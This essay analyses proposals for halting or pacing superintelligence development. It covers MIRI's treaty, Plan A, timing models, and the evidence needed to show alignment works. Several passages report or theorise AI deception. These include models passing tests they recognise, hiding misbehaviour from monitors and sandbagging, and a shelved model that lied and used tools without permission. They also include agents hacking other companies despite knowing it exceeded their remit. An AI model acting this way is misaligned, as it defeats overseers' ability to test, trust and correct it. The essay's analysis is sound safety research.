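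Changing the assumptions usually doesn't change the best wait by much. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If ordinary medical progress doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, it would rise to about 15, because fewer people would die during the wait. MIRI's proposal allows specialised AI for drug discovery, and the better that AI worked, the longer a halt could be justified.

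The model also assumes that safety research keeps reducing the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the fastest progress once developers have a system close to ASI that they can study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly. MIRI wants to stop well before that point. If a halt slowed safety research, as some critics expect, a long one would reduce the risk by less than these figures indicate.

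Bostrom doesn't treat the model as a policy recommendation. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people was the correct approach, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He had also planned to analyse the question in terms of reducing existential risk, but his note to online readers says he set this aside for future work that "might never get done".

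Some readers still found the paper alarming. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI. His *Full speed ahead* calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, older people generally gain more from an early launch. Häggström is 58, but his own concern is that AI might kill him before he turns 65.

### Counting future generations

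For people who care mainly about humanity's long-run survival, the deaths of individuals during a delay matter much less than the risk of human extinction. For them, the main danger of waiting is that something other than AI destroys humanity first. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs that danger against the risk of extinction from AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

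A simplified version needs only a small change to Bostrom's formula. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, set here at 0.1% for illustration because nobody knows the true figure. Let m₁ be zero, assuming a successful ASI would remove those dangers. The table compares the best waits for people alive today with those for humanity's survival.

| Starting risk from ASI | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
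|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none | 79 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 170 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 8 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 234 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15 years | 44 years |
| 95% | 50% | 4.8 years | 9 years |

The disagreement is greatest when safety research is slow. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by only 1% a year, people alive today would do best to launch immediately, because most of them would die before waiting helped much. Humanity as a whole would do best to wait 170 years.

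These figures also give some support to the argument that a halt that is too long is better than one that is too short. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting the ideal 38 years gives humanity about a 95% chance of surviving both ASI and the other dangers. Waiting 100 years, about six decades too long, lowers this to 90%. Launching after nine years, which is the best time for people alive today but about three decades too early for humanity's survival, lowers it to about 81%.

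But even on this view, the halt should end. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have only about a 50% chance of surviving another 700 years without ASI. If the other dangers were greater, the halt should be shorter. At 1% a year, the best wait in the same example would fall from 38 years to 17.

Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. That argument assumes humanity survives the delay and can still build a great future afterwards, which a permanent halt would give up.

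### Those who would accept a permanent ban

Some people would consider a permanent halt a success. The *Scientific American* essay *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* says "there is no solution" to the problem of controlling or aligning advanced AI. It relies on work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people can't fully understand or predict even today's systems, and so can't hope to control much smarter ones. If that is right, MIRI's conditions about alignment can never be met, and a halt that depended on them should last forever.

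In Bostrom's model, too, people alive today would live longer on average without ASI if the risk of catastrophe were above 97% and safety research could never reduce it. But the claim that alignment is impossible is much stronger than the claim that nobody knows how to do it. Researchers' failure to understand today's models doesn't show that they could never understand a different kind of AI designed to be easier to predict.

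MIRI believes that alignment is very hard but possible, so it has a reason to want good exit conditions. Allies who think alignment is impossible have no such reason, and might oppose any attempt to write exit conditions. Under the draft's voting rules, they could keep the halt in place by persuading just one government, either the United States or China.

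## The rival plan: a US-China deal that schedules the end in advance

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which follows an international agreement through to superintelligence and gives dates for the main stages. The nonprofit is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which companies race to build superintelligence and the race probably ends in extinction or rule by a small elite. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

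The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) announced the plan and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is presented as a year-by-year story in which ASI arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not one of the authors, explains on Astral Codex Ten that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave realistically. The story can therefore show where good decisions might lead, but it is not evidence that an American government would make them.

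### From a deal to superintelligence

The United States and China begin by taking joint control of AI chips. Only a few companies design or make them, so the two governments tell those companies to supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check. They also search for existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. By the plan's estimate, this search would find 98.5% of them. Each government then moves its chips to licensed data centres that the other can audit. The monitoring technology does not exist yet, but Alexander thinks engineers could have it ready in one or two years.

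Meanwhile, all new training stops. According to *Executive summary* (2026), a blogger's digest that quotes the plan at length, training resumes only after a long negotiation. From then on, the leading companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. They keep the model weights private because a secret project could use them to reach ASI sooner.

In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek start training more capable AI again. They work under a capability ceiling that the US and China raise at the same time and the same rate. The companies can sell what they build, and people everywhere can use it.

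Each time Plan A's regulators raised the ceiling, they would have to predict what not-yet-trained models would be able to do, the problem that led MIRI to limit computation instead. Raising the ceiling in small steps would presumably help, since a model that turned out slightly too capable would be less dangerous than one that was far too capable.

The second pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Lifland expects AIs to reach this level about five years after the deal starts, and in the scenario ASI follows about five years later. Without the deal, the authors expect the step from this level to ASI to take only two months, so most of the plan's benefit comes from slowing this step.

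During the pause, up to billions of these AIs work on alignment. Governments keep them in secure, closely monitored data centres, because nobody knows yet whether they are aligned. At first, people get whatever useful work they can out of AIs they don't fully trust, and use it to make the next ones more trustworthy. Once the AIs do honest research, they can put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem. In the best case, they replace today's kind of AI with a more mathematical kind, and prove that it is aligned or at least accepts correction. People also have to decide which values the AIs should have, and how far they should obey governments.

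Other AIs do ordinary jobs. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that in the scenario the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. The government supports everyone else with a "citizen's dividend". Support for resuming AI development might shrink under MIRI's halt as researchers and investors moved on, but under Plan A most voters' income would depend on AI, and the political pressure would probably be to go faster.

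Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, people give the AIs the final say over a few especially dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make everyday policy. The AIs then meet a stricter standard of proof before developing ASI, because a method that aligns an AI at the level of a human expert might fail on a far more intelligent one.

### How firm is the date?

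Nothing in the plan expires in 2040. Alexander writes that ASI comes so soon after the handover just for "narrative flow", and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. Lifland also makes the last step depend on very high confidence in alignment, which happens to take five years in the scenario.

Plan A therefore gives an order of work and an expected end date for the slowdown, but somebody still has to decide that the work is good enough. MIRI's halt has the same exit condition. The main difference is that under Plan A, governments would already have raised the ceiling many times before that decision, so even if they never agreed on the last step, people would have AIs far more capable than today's. If the two governments in MIRI's plan never agreed, AI would stay roughly where it was when the treaty took effect.

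The plan aims for a date because the deal might fall apart, and because cheaper chips and better algorithms would make it harder to enforce. A secret project could also use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found, though by the plan's calculations it would need more than a decade to produce an AI that could give its owner a decisive advantage. These risks suggest finishing within a decade or two, but they don't make alignment any easier. If researchers still hadn't solved alignment in 2040, governments would have to choose between building ASI anyway and relying on a deal that was getting weaker.

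### Plan A or a shutdown

Plan A also describes some alternatives, which Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) lists as sabotaging China's AI projects to gain time (Plan B), spending America's lead on safety (Plan C), racing to ASI (Plan D), and shutting everything down (Plan S).

Plan S is closest to what MIRI wants, but its preferred version has a much shorter halt than the decades MIRI wants to allow for. According to the proposal, the best versions "acknowledge that the deal will eventually end". Governments would stop making the most advanced AIs more capable, spend several years planning, and then resume. Lifland has in mind a halt of at least three to five years, followed by slower progress than in Plan A.

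The authors recommend Plan S to people who expect a stable deal and think that building more capable AIs early in the deal would be dangerous or not much help to alignment research. They recommend Plan A to people who expect an unstable deal and think that building those AIs would be safe and helpful. They think even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within about a decade.

This advice doesn't cover people who expect the deal to be unstable and also think more capable AIs would be dangerous. MIRI is close to that position, since it doesn't expect a treaty to hold forever and considers AIs at the level of top experts much too risky to build. Both plans look bad on those assumptions, and it isn't obvious which is worse.

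Lifland explains his preference by imagining that the deal collapses after three years. Under Plan A, people would have spent those years using better AIs to study alignment and improve how governments make decisions. Under Plan S, they would have gained time but done much less research. He also guesses that a shutdown is more likely to collapse, because the better AIs under Plan A could help people find ways to hold the deal together, though he isn't confident about this.

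Lifland also sees advantages in Plan S. Its first phase is simpler and harder to get wrong, whereas under Plan A governments might misjudge the danger and raise the ceiling too quickly. Companies would also accumulate chips under Plan A, which would make any later race faster, as Tom Davidson warns in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If Lifland thought the deal was very unlikely to fail, he would rate the two plans about equally, with Plan S possibly better. Even then, he would want the world to build ASI within roughly 30 to 100 years, because of other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

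The authors don't hold their preference very strongly. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". A reader there suggested making a shutdown more durable by destroying many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. The reader estimated that if the deal then failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AIs again would take 10 to 20 years.

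The author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but described how it could go wrong. In the scenario, governments in 2040 are still negotiating how to restart AI development safely and fairly, and it seems as if they will never agree. Meanwhile, a secret project is a few years from automating AI research. Critics have the same fear about MIRI's treaty, and here it comes from someone who takes a shutdown seriously. Destroying the factories would also delay a legitimate restart, because governments would have to rebuild them even after agreeing that alignment was solved.

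### Does MIRI's draft lack an exit plan?

Larsen argued about this with Raymond Arnold in the LessWrong comments on MIRI's report. LessWrong is a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, and Arnold works for Lightcone, the organisation that runs it. Arnold had listed several arguments for Plan A that he didn't find convincing, and one was that MIRI's treaty has no exit plan.

Arnold didn't think Plan A had much more of an exit plan than MIRI's treaty, which sets up an international body that can change the restrictions. He expected researchers to eventually produce credible safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. He thought judging them would be "pretty straightforward" for the body. Anything more specific felt "pretty fake" to him, because the people making the decision would know more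 than anyone does now.

If the body started approving AI development, Larsen replied, "aren't we basically just back in the plan A regime?" He agreed that development should wait for credible safety cases, though he would accept some that didn't show the AI was aligned. His bigger complaint was that MIRI's treaty would slow safety research on current kinds of AI, when it should speed that research up. He thought it reasonable to describe this as not having a good exit plan.

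Arnold answered that MIRI clearly does want humanity to build ASI eventually. He thought both plans start by getting control of the race and differ mostly in what governments should aim for soon afterwards.

Arnold and Larsen meant different things by an exit plan. Arnold was defending a procedure for ending the halt, while Larsen was criticising the exit route, meaning the work that would make it safe to end. Arnold was too optimistic about the procedure, because either the United States or China could veto even an excellent safety case.

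Larsen's criticism of the route is stronger, though the draft isn't quite as restrictive as he implied. Scher and colleagues let the Coalition Technical Body authorise large training runs for safety tests. Another commenter thought the international body would simply give a government safety team more computing power for its experiments once independent researchers had confirmed the need. The draft allows this, but as an exception that either government could veto. In Plan A, the main reason for building advanced AIs is to use them for safety research.

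Larsen also exaggerated when he suggested that approving development would turn MIRI's halt into Plan A. MIRI could accept a council approving one carefully designed system after waiting 20 years and still oppose Plan A, under which governments would raise a ceiling throughout the early 2030s.

### Who would decide under Plan A?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong in July 2026, finds a gap in Plan A much like the one in MIRI's draft. Plan A includes almost nothing on how the US and Chinese governments would agree on which uses of AI chips to permit. It does explain in great detail how each government would monitor the other's chips, and it describes how each could cripple the other. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly move in. Under this arrangement, which Plan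 A calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", both countries would lose their chips if the deal collapsed.

The critique quotes an example from the plan, set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while people are using it. This could be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests done before a model's release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The President calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The plan predicts that governments will ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

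The critic objects that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling every dispute by power. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a formal dispute procedure that is supposed to produce different results from a contest of power. Without something similar, a government joining Plan A would be giving its main rival the means to wreck its economy, with no agreed steps between an argument and that outcome. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". There is also little reason to think that the more powerful side would be right about which AI research is safe.

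One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and thought they had made the best choice. They would gladly adopt a better system of international governance if somebody proposed one, and might work on one themselves later. Even without one, the author argued, letting governments see each other's research and handle problems case by case would be a significant improvement on the present race.

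That is a good defence of Plan A against doing nothing, but a weak one against MIRI's draft, which does have a decision procedure. The critic answered that the lack of structure would also make governments less willing to sign. The critic added that the threat of mutual destruction works better with nuclear weapons, because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the warning sign of dangerous AI would be the opinion of experts who often disagree.

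The critic also suspects that the gap would be hard to fill, because any procedure that suited the United States would probably not suit China. MIRI's solution is to give both countries a veto, which risks deadlock.

The two plans also differ in what happens when the deciding governments can't agree. Under MIRI's draft, the restrictions stay in place. In the US-China plan's continual learning example, the research would have continued if Xi had refused, unless the United States was prepared to escalate. That plan's own summary, quoted in *Executive summary*, is that governments will look at each other's research, discuss anything they dislike and "perhaps agree to ban it". The capability ceiling is a partial exception, because the two countries are supposed to raise it together and either could presumably refuse. But if they disagree about a new technique under the ceiling, the research goes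 ahead by default.

A halt that continues by default could outlast the danger, but allowing new techniques by default could let one spread before anyone has shown that it is safe. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement illustrated the second problem with a hypothetical. An Indian company publishes a paper on a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Some academics feel that the AI has also become smarter, though the standard tests don't show it. By the time American officials have discussed this with Indian regulators, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody thinks it worth a diplomatic fight. A month later, signs emerge that the technique may make AIs more inclined to scheme, but the President is busy with a war and a conference.

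The commenter doubted that governments could slow progress in algorithms more than twofold this way, but was more confident that they could control physical objects such as chips and factories. Plan A relies on controlling both.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged part of this problem in a later proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, which discusses a rule for American companies that would tie the pace of AI development to its risk. The proposal says that a well-run version "would be ideal", but that the rule would be less robust under a malicious or incompetent government because risk assessment is subjective. Under Plan A, two rival governments would have to make such assessments together for a decade.

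### Could AIs do the alignment work?

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen spelled out, but he doubts that it would work. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that people working with AIs on alignment would probably "converge on wrong answers". He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen to it.

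But Soares doesn't think that attempting Plan A would necessarily be fatal. It might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot". He could imagine humanity surviving this way if it were especially competent and lucky. Soares calls this move from Plan A to a halt an "off-ramp", a word he and Yudkowsky have also used for the way out of a halt.

Leaders who took that off-ramp would have to give up at least the future growth of a boom they had come to rely on, but they could keep benefiting from the AIs they had. They would also have inspectors, monitored data centres and some experience of working with the rival government, which would make a halt easier to enforce than today. It is doubtful whether they would recognise the evidence, especially if their own AIs were telling them that alignment was going well.

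MIRI's deeper objection is that an AI capable of solving alignment would already be dangerous. To align an ASI, a researcher would have to understand how a mind smarter than any human could end up with the wrong goals and hide them, and then design one that wouldn't. An AI that understood all this would also know a great deal about hiding its own goals. People would need to trust it before they had any reliable way to make an AI trustworthy.

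Plan A depends on there being a level of ability at which AIs can do this research but can't yet take over, and on governments being able to stop there. Alexander says AIs at the level of top experts would still be fairly similar to today's, so the alignment methods that more or less work now might more or less work on them too. Larsen thinks it plausible that such AIs could do research that humanity's survival depends on, but he isn't confident. If they couldn't, he says, Plan A would try to fall back on human intelligence augmentation or something similar. He also thinks rejecting Plan A makes sense only if one believes a very strong version of the claim that current alignment plans are doomed.

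Some critics believe something like that. One commenter argued that the things AIs do well now, or soon will, are not what holds alignment research back.

AI's record in mathematics is a reason to take Plan A's bet seriously. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It came during a wave of AI results in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong,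 counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. These results show that AIs can do more than repeat what people already know.

In mathematics, though, people don't have to trust the AI, because a computer can reject any proof that contains a mistake and the AI can keep trying. Some alignment research might work like this, especially if researchers developed the mathematical kind of AI that Plan A hopes for. But a computer can check only that a proof establishes a particular statement, not that the statement captures what people mean by a safe AI, and for many questions in alignment nobody has found a precise statement to prove.

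AI models have done less well on research that can't be checked automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

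That last weakness would matter a lot in Plan A, where AIs would do most of the alignment research and probably much of the reviewing. If they shared a preference for their own kind of answer, a bad idea could pass many reviews. Soares's prediction could come true in this way without any AI intending to deceive anyone.

Epoch tested models from late 2026, but Plan A would use the AIs of the mid-2030s. By definition, an AI as good as the best human experts would do Epoch's tasks at least as well as Epoch's staff. The tests are therefore better evidence against relying on AIs for alignment research now than in ten years. They also can't address MIRI's main worry, which is that an AI might have the wrong goals. Training may reduce an AI's research mistakes, but an AI with the wrong goals might produce excellent research on everything except how to correct those goals.

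People could try to catch both problems by checking the work themselves, but at most tens of thousands have the skills, and there would be far too much for them to check. If the AIs produced 10 billion researcher-years of work and 50,000 people checked it full-time for the five years of the pause, each person would have to cover 40,000 researcher-years of work every year. Computers could check the formal proofs, but for nearly everything else people would have to decide which AIs to believe.

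## Could anyone tell that alignment was solved?

People would have to decide which AIs to believe about alignment under Plan A, and which researchers to believe under MIRI's halt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that humanity could lift the halt once it has "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe. They expect this to take years or decades. They think the field lacks "even a theoretical roadmap" for solving the known safety problems, and that there are probably undiscovered ones too.

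Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 set similar standards. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for broad scientific consensus, and Plan A calls for people to be very sure that their AIs are aligned. OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", which covers stopping but not restarting. These proposals all describe how sure people should be, but they hardly mention what people should have observed first.

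### What people would need to observe

Scher and colleagues want the alignment field to have spent years successfully solving problems. An inspector could start with the failures they list in today's models, such as users tricking a model into forbidden outputs and models exploiting loopholes in their tasks. But even if these failures stopped for ten years, researchers would have spent most of that time on much the same models, because the halt would stop anyone from training larger ones. The record might mostly show that researchers had come to know a few old systems very well.

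A record of avoiding harm would be even weaker evidence that alignment was solved. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an aligned AI can cause harm by accident, while a misaligned one may never cause any. Courts face a similar problem in negligence cases. They ask what a person could have known at the time and try to ignore how things turned out. Großmann wants researchers to take the same approach to AI by deciding in advance what a system is supposed to do and judging it against that.

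It would take a great many tests to show that a model almost never fails. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, then by a standard statistical rule its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So 3,000 passed tests are compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000, and a system that handled a million tasks a day at that rate would fail 1,000 times a day. Showing that the rate was below one in a billion would take about 3 billion passed tests. The result would hold only if real use resembled the tests.

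MIRI's other scientific condition, an established consensus that methods for aligning ASI work, is easier to picture. Most qualified researchers would have to agree that a particular method would work on an ASI. But Großmann doubts that anyone can solve alignment once and for all, because people's values conflict and change over time, and AI may itself change them. If that is right, MIRI's conditions can't be met.

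The objection is weaker if researchers aim only for an ASI that reliably lets people correct it or switch it off, which wouldn't require them to settle what humanity values. Großmann would rather treat safety as continuous work, in which people adjust AI systems and institutions as problems appear. That seems right for today's AI, but it assumes that people will still be able to make those adjustments, which they couldn't do if an ASI resisted correction.

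### Why success on weaker systems may not carry over

Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Researchers would have to prepare for those problems using evidence from systems too weak to pose that danger.

An AI's good behaviour could badly mislead people about whether alignment was solved. An AI with the wrong goals that can't yet overpower its makers has a reason to behave well, because they would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. Once it can overpower them, that reason disappears. Its behaviour could then change completely without any change in its goals, so people would see the same long record of good behaviour from an aligned AI and a patient misaligned one.

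A system could also fail without having planned anything. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses the example of two things people might want, meals prepared and customer satisfaction, where only some combinations are physically possible. An AI that cared only about the number of meals might increase it by running a better kitchen while it had few options, and the customers would be happy. With far more options, it might find a way to produce enormous numbers of meals that nobody would want to eat. Researchers who had seen only the well-run kitchen would have thought the AI's goal was fine.

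The paper's formal model shows that catastrophic outcomes remain possible under a wide class of alignment tests, even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees, but it gives little indication of how likely they are. Machine learning tends to favour simple solutions, and the paper leaves open how this would affect the chance of ending up with a disastrous goal.

People have sometimes got a dangerous first attempt right by relying on theory. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't find out by experiment, so they calculated that the reaction would lose heat faster than it produced it, and they were right. But in 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the lithium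 isotopes in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Nuclear physics was by then a mature science with years of experiments behind it, and alignment researchers have no theory nearly as good.

Raising AI capabilities in small steps would reduce the problem, because each new system would be only slightly more capable than those already tested. But one of the steps would still produce the first system able to take over, and people might not know which one. Barnett and Scher note that researchers don't know how to establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that a model might deliberately underperform on a test.

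### How far can people trust today's tests?

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its own actions accurately. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission.

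This is good evidence that tests can find real problems, and that a company will sometimes act on them at a commercial cost. But it weakens the hope that the record will improve steadily. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, but the new model was less honest about its work. OpenAI had already planned the release, so the results were presumably a surprise.

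A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. If a later model like this does better on the same tests, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned to avoid the failures that the tests detect. Großmann cites research in which developers trained models against a monitor that read their written reasoning, which encouraged the models to hide their misbehaviour.

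Models may also learn about the tests themselves. Großmann describes a 2026 experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts about how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about a test can raise a model's score.

A passed test can be much weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned system can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system is aligned, and that an aligned system passes a test 95% of the time. If a misaligned system passes only 5% of the time, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 95%. If the misaligned system can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance to only 51%. Running ten similar tests would hardly help, because a system that could recognise one could probably recognise the others.

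An AI can also understand the rules without following them. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, some recognised that the attack went beyond what their developers intended. Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". That agent would presumably have done well on a test of what it was allowed to do.

Developers could instead screen training data to try to prevent misalignment, but a screen can catch only the kinds of bad data its designers know how to recognise.

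If a misaligned AI wrote training data for its successors and could test many versions against the screen used to check that data, it might learn what the screen missed. It could then produce data that passed but still made the next model misaligned. People who relied on AIs to build better AIs would therefore need evidence about the AI that wrote the data, as well as about the data itself.

A long record also requires tests whose results people can compare from year to year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by 22 September it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. Better tests are welcome, and running them on older models makes comparison possible. But over ten or twenty years, the tests might change so much that nobody could tell whether the models had improved.

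### What better evidence might look like

A developer could bring the evidence together in a safety case, which has to state the argument's assumptions so that critics can attack them one at a time. For a weaker AI, the argument can rest on the claim that the system couldn't do serious damage even if it tried. An ASI by definition could, so the whole case would rest on the claim that it wouldn't want to, which is much harder to support.

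Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Officials under pressure to end a halt might likewise assume that an ASI is safe when they review its safety case.

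Preregistered predictions would be harder to bias toward a desired conclusion. Before anyone trained a new model, researchers would publish what they expected it to do, such as how often it would misreport its actions in a given set of tasks. If the predictions came true for many new models over several years, people would have good reason to think researchers understood how training shapes behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that they do not yet understand this.

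This might be the best way to make MIRI's condition about a record measurable, since anyone could check the score. Its main weakness is that researchers could predict common behaviour very well and still miss behaviour that occurs once in a billion tasks, or only when a system is able to take over.

Researchers can also look inside a model and try to work out what its weights and internal activity mean, a field called interpretability. One way to test interpretability methods is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

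Suppose auditors could eventually find 95% of such flaws, with no false alarms. If a new system had a 50% chance of being flawed before the audit, a clean result would reduce that chance to about 5%. That would be a great improvement, but Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and would surely not accept 5% either. The real chance might also be higher, because researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and a flaw that developed by itself in a much smarter system might look quite different.

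Mathematical proof can cover situations nobody has tested, so it seems to offer more certainty than any of this, but Großmann describes several results on how difficult such proofs can be. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means the work can become unmanageable as the network grows. For systems that can carry out any computation, checking whether they satisfy an alignment property is undecidable, meaning no procedure gives the right answer in every case.

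These are worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges. They are less discouraging than they sound, because people need only one system that they can prove safe, not a procedure that works for every possible AI. They could design that system with the proof in mind, as engineers have done for some small operating systems, but nobody knows how to build a capable general AI this way.

Even a valid proof would depend on assumptions about the world. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind together. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction, which makes the same knowledge useful for building a weapon. A proof that the AI would never help with dangerous work could have been correct before the pathogen appeared and no longer apply afterward. This is another reason to prove something narrower, such as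 that the system will always accept correction.

### Experiments that the halt would stop

Some of the most useful evidence would come from experiments that a halt prevents. Researchers would want to test an alignment method on more capable AI, but governments would want to know that the method works before letting anyone build such AI. Unless the halt made an exception for these experiments, it could last longer than necessary.

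The research restrictions add to the difficulty. Under Article VIII of the MIRI draft, a division of the Coalition Technical Body classifies restricted research as either Controlled, which may continue under monitoring, or Banned, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Some alignment methods also make AI more useful. Training a model on people's preferences, now a standard alignment method, helped turn language models into popular chatbots. If someone discovered an equally important method during the halt, officials might ban it as an improvement in training. Other scientists then couldn't study it, so it couldn't add to the field's record or help produce a consensus.

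The draft doesn't settle where the line would go, and a MIRI team member conceded in an online discussion that they didn't have good answers about the details yet.

Researchers could avoid part of the problem by using existing models, dozens of which were trained above the draft's ceiling. A team could develop a theory on small models, publish its predictions about larger ones it hadn't examined, and then check those predictions. This would test whether methods carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, but only up to the level AI had reached when the halt began.

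One LessWrong commenter on MIRI's report agreed that the world might need to halt for decades but thought a ban on research would do great damage to alignment. Besides time, researchers benefit from money, talent, computing power, and smarter AIs to assist them and to experiment on. The commenter wanted them to work with the most capable models they could study at minimal risk. Control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them, would help decide which models those were.

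Another commenter replied, in effect, that the governing body could grant a safety team the computing power it needed. That would help a team whose experiments were too large for the ordinary limits, but it would help less if the team needed a more capable model, because somebody would have to build one first, and each new model would bring its own risks.

MIRI also fears that research meant to make AI safe could make it more powerful first, since a partial understanding might be enough to build more efficient systems but not to align them. For example, interpretability researchers who understood why a model was good at something might be able to get the same ability from a much smaller one. Each such discovery would bring dangerous training closer to being possible on computers that nobody monitors. The research could therefore weaken the halt while producing evidence for ending it.

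Some kinds of alignment research reveal more than others about how to build better models. Testing whether an existing model lies about its work probably reveals little, and it would be foolish for a halt to stop such tests. The case for training more capable models is much weaker, particularly early in a halt, when researchers would still have a lot to learn from existing ones. After twenty years, there might not be much left to learn from them.

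Barnett and Scher expect more AI activities to be permitted as people understand AI better. One of the research questions they list, but don't answer, is what conditions would make it safe for a highly secure, monitored project to continue developing advanced AI during the halt, perhaps as an international scientific collaboration.

### Whose agreement would make a consensus?

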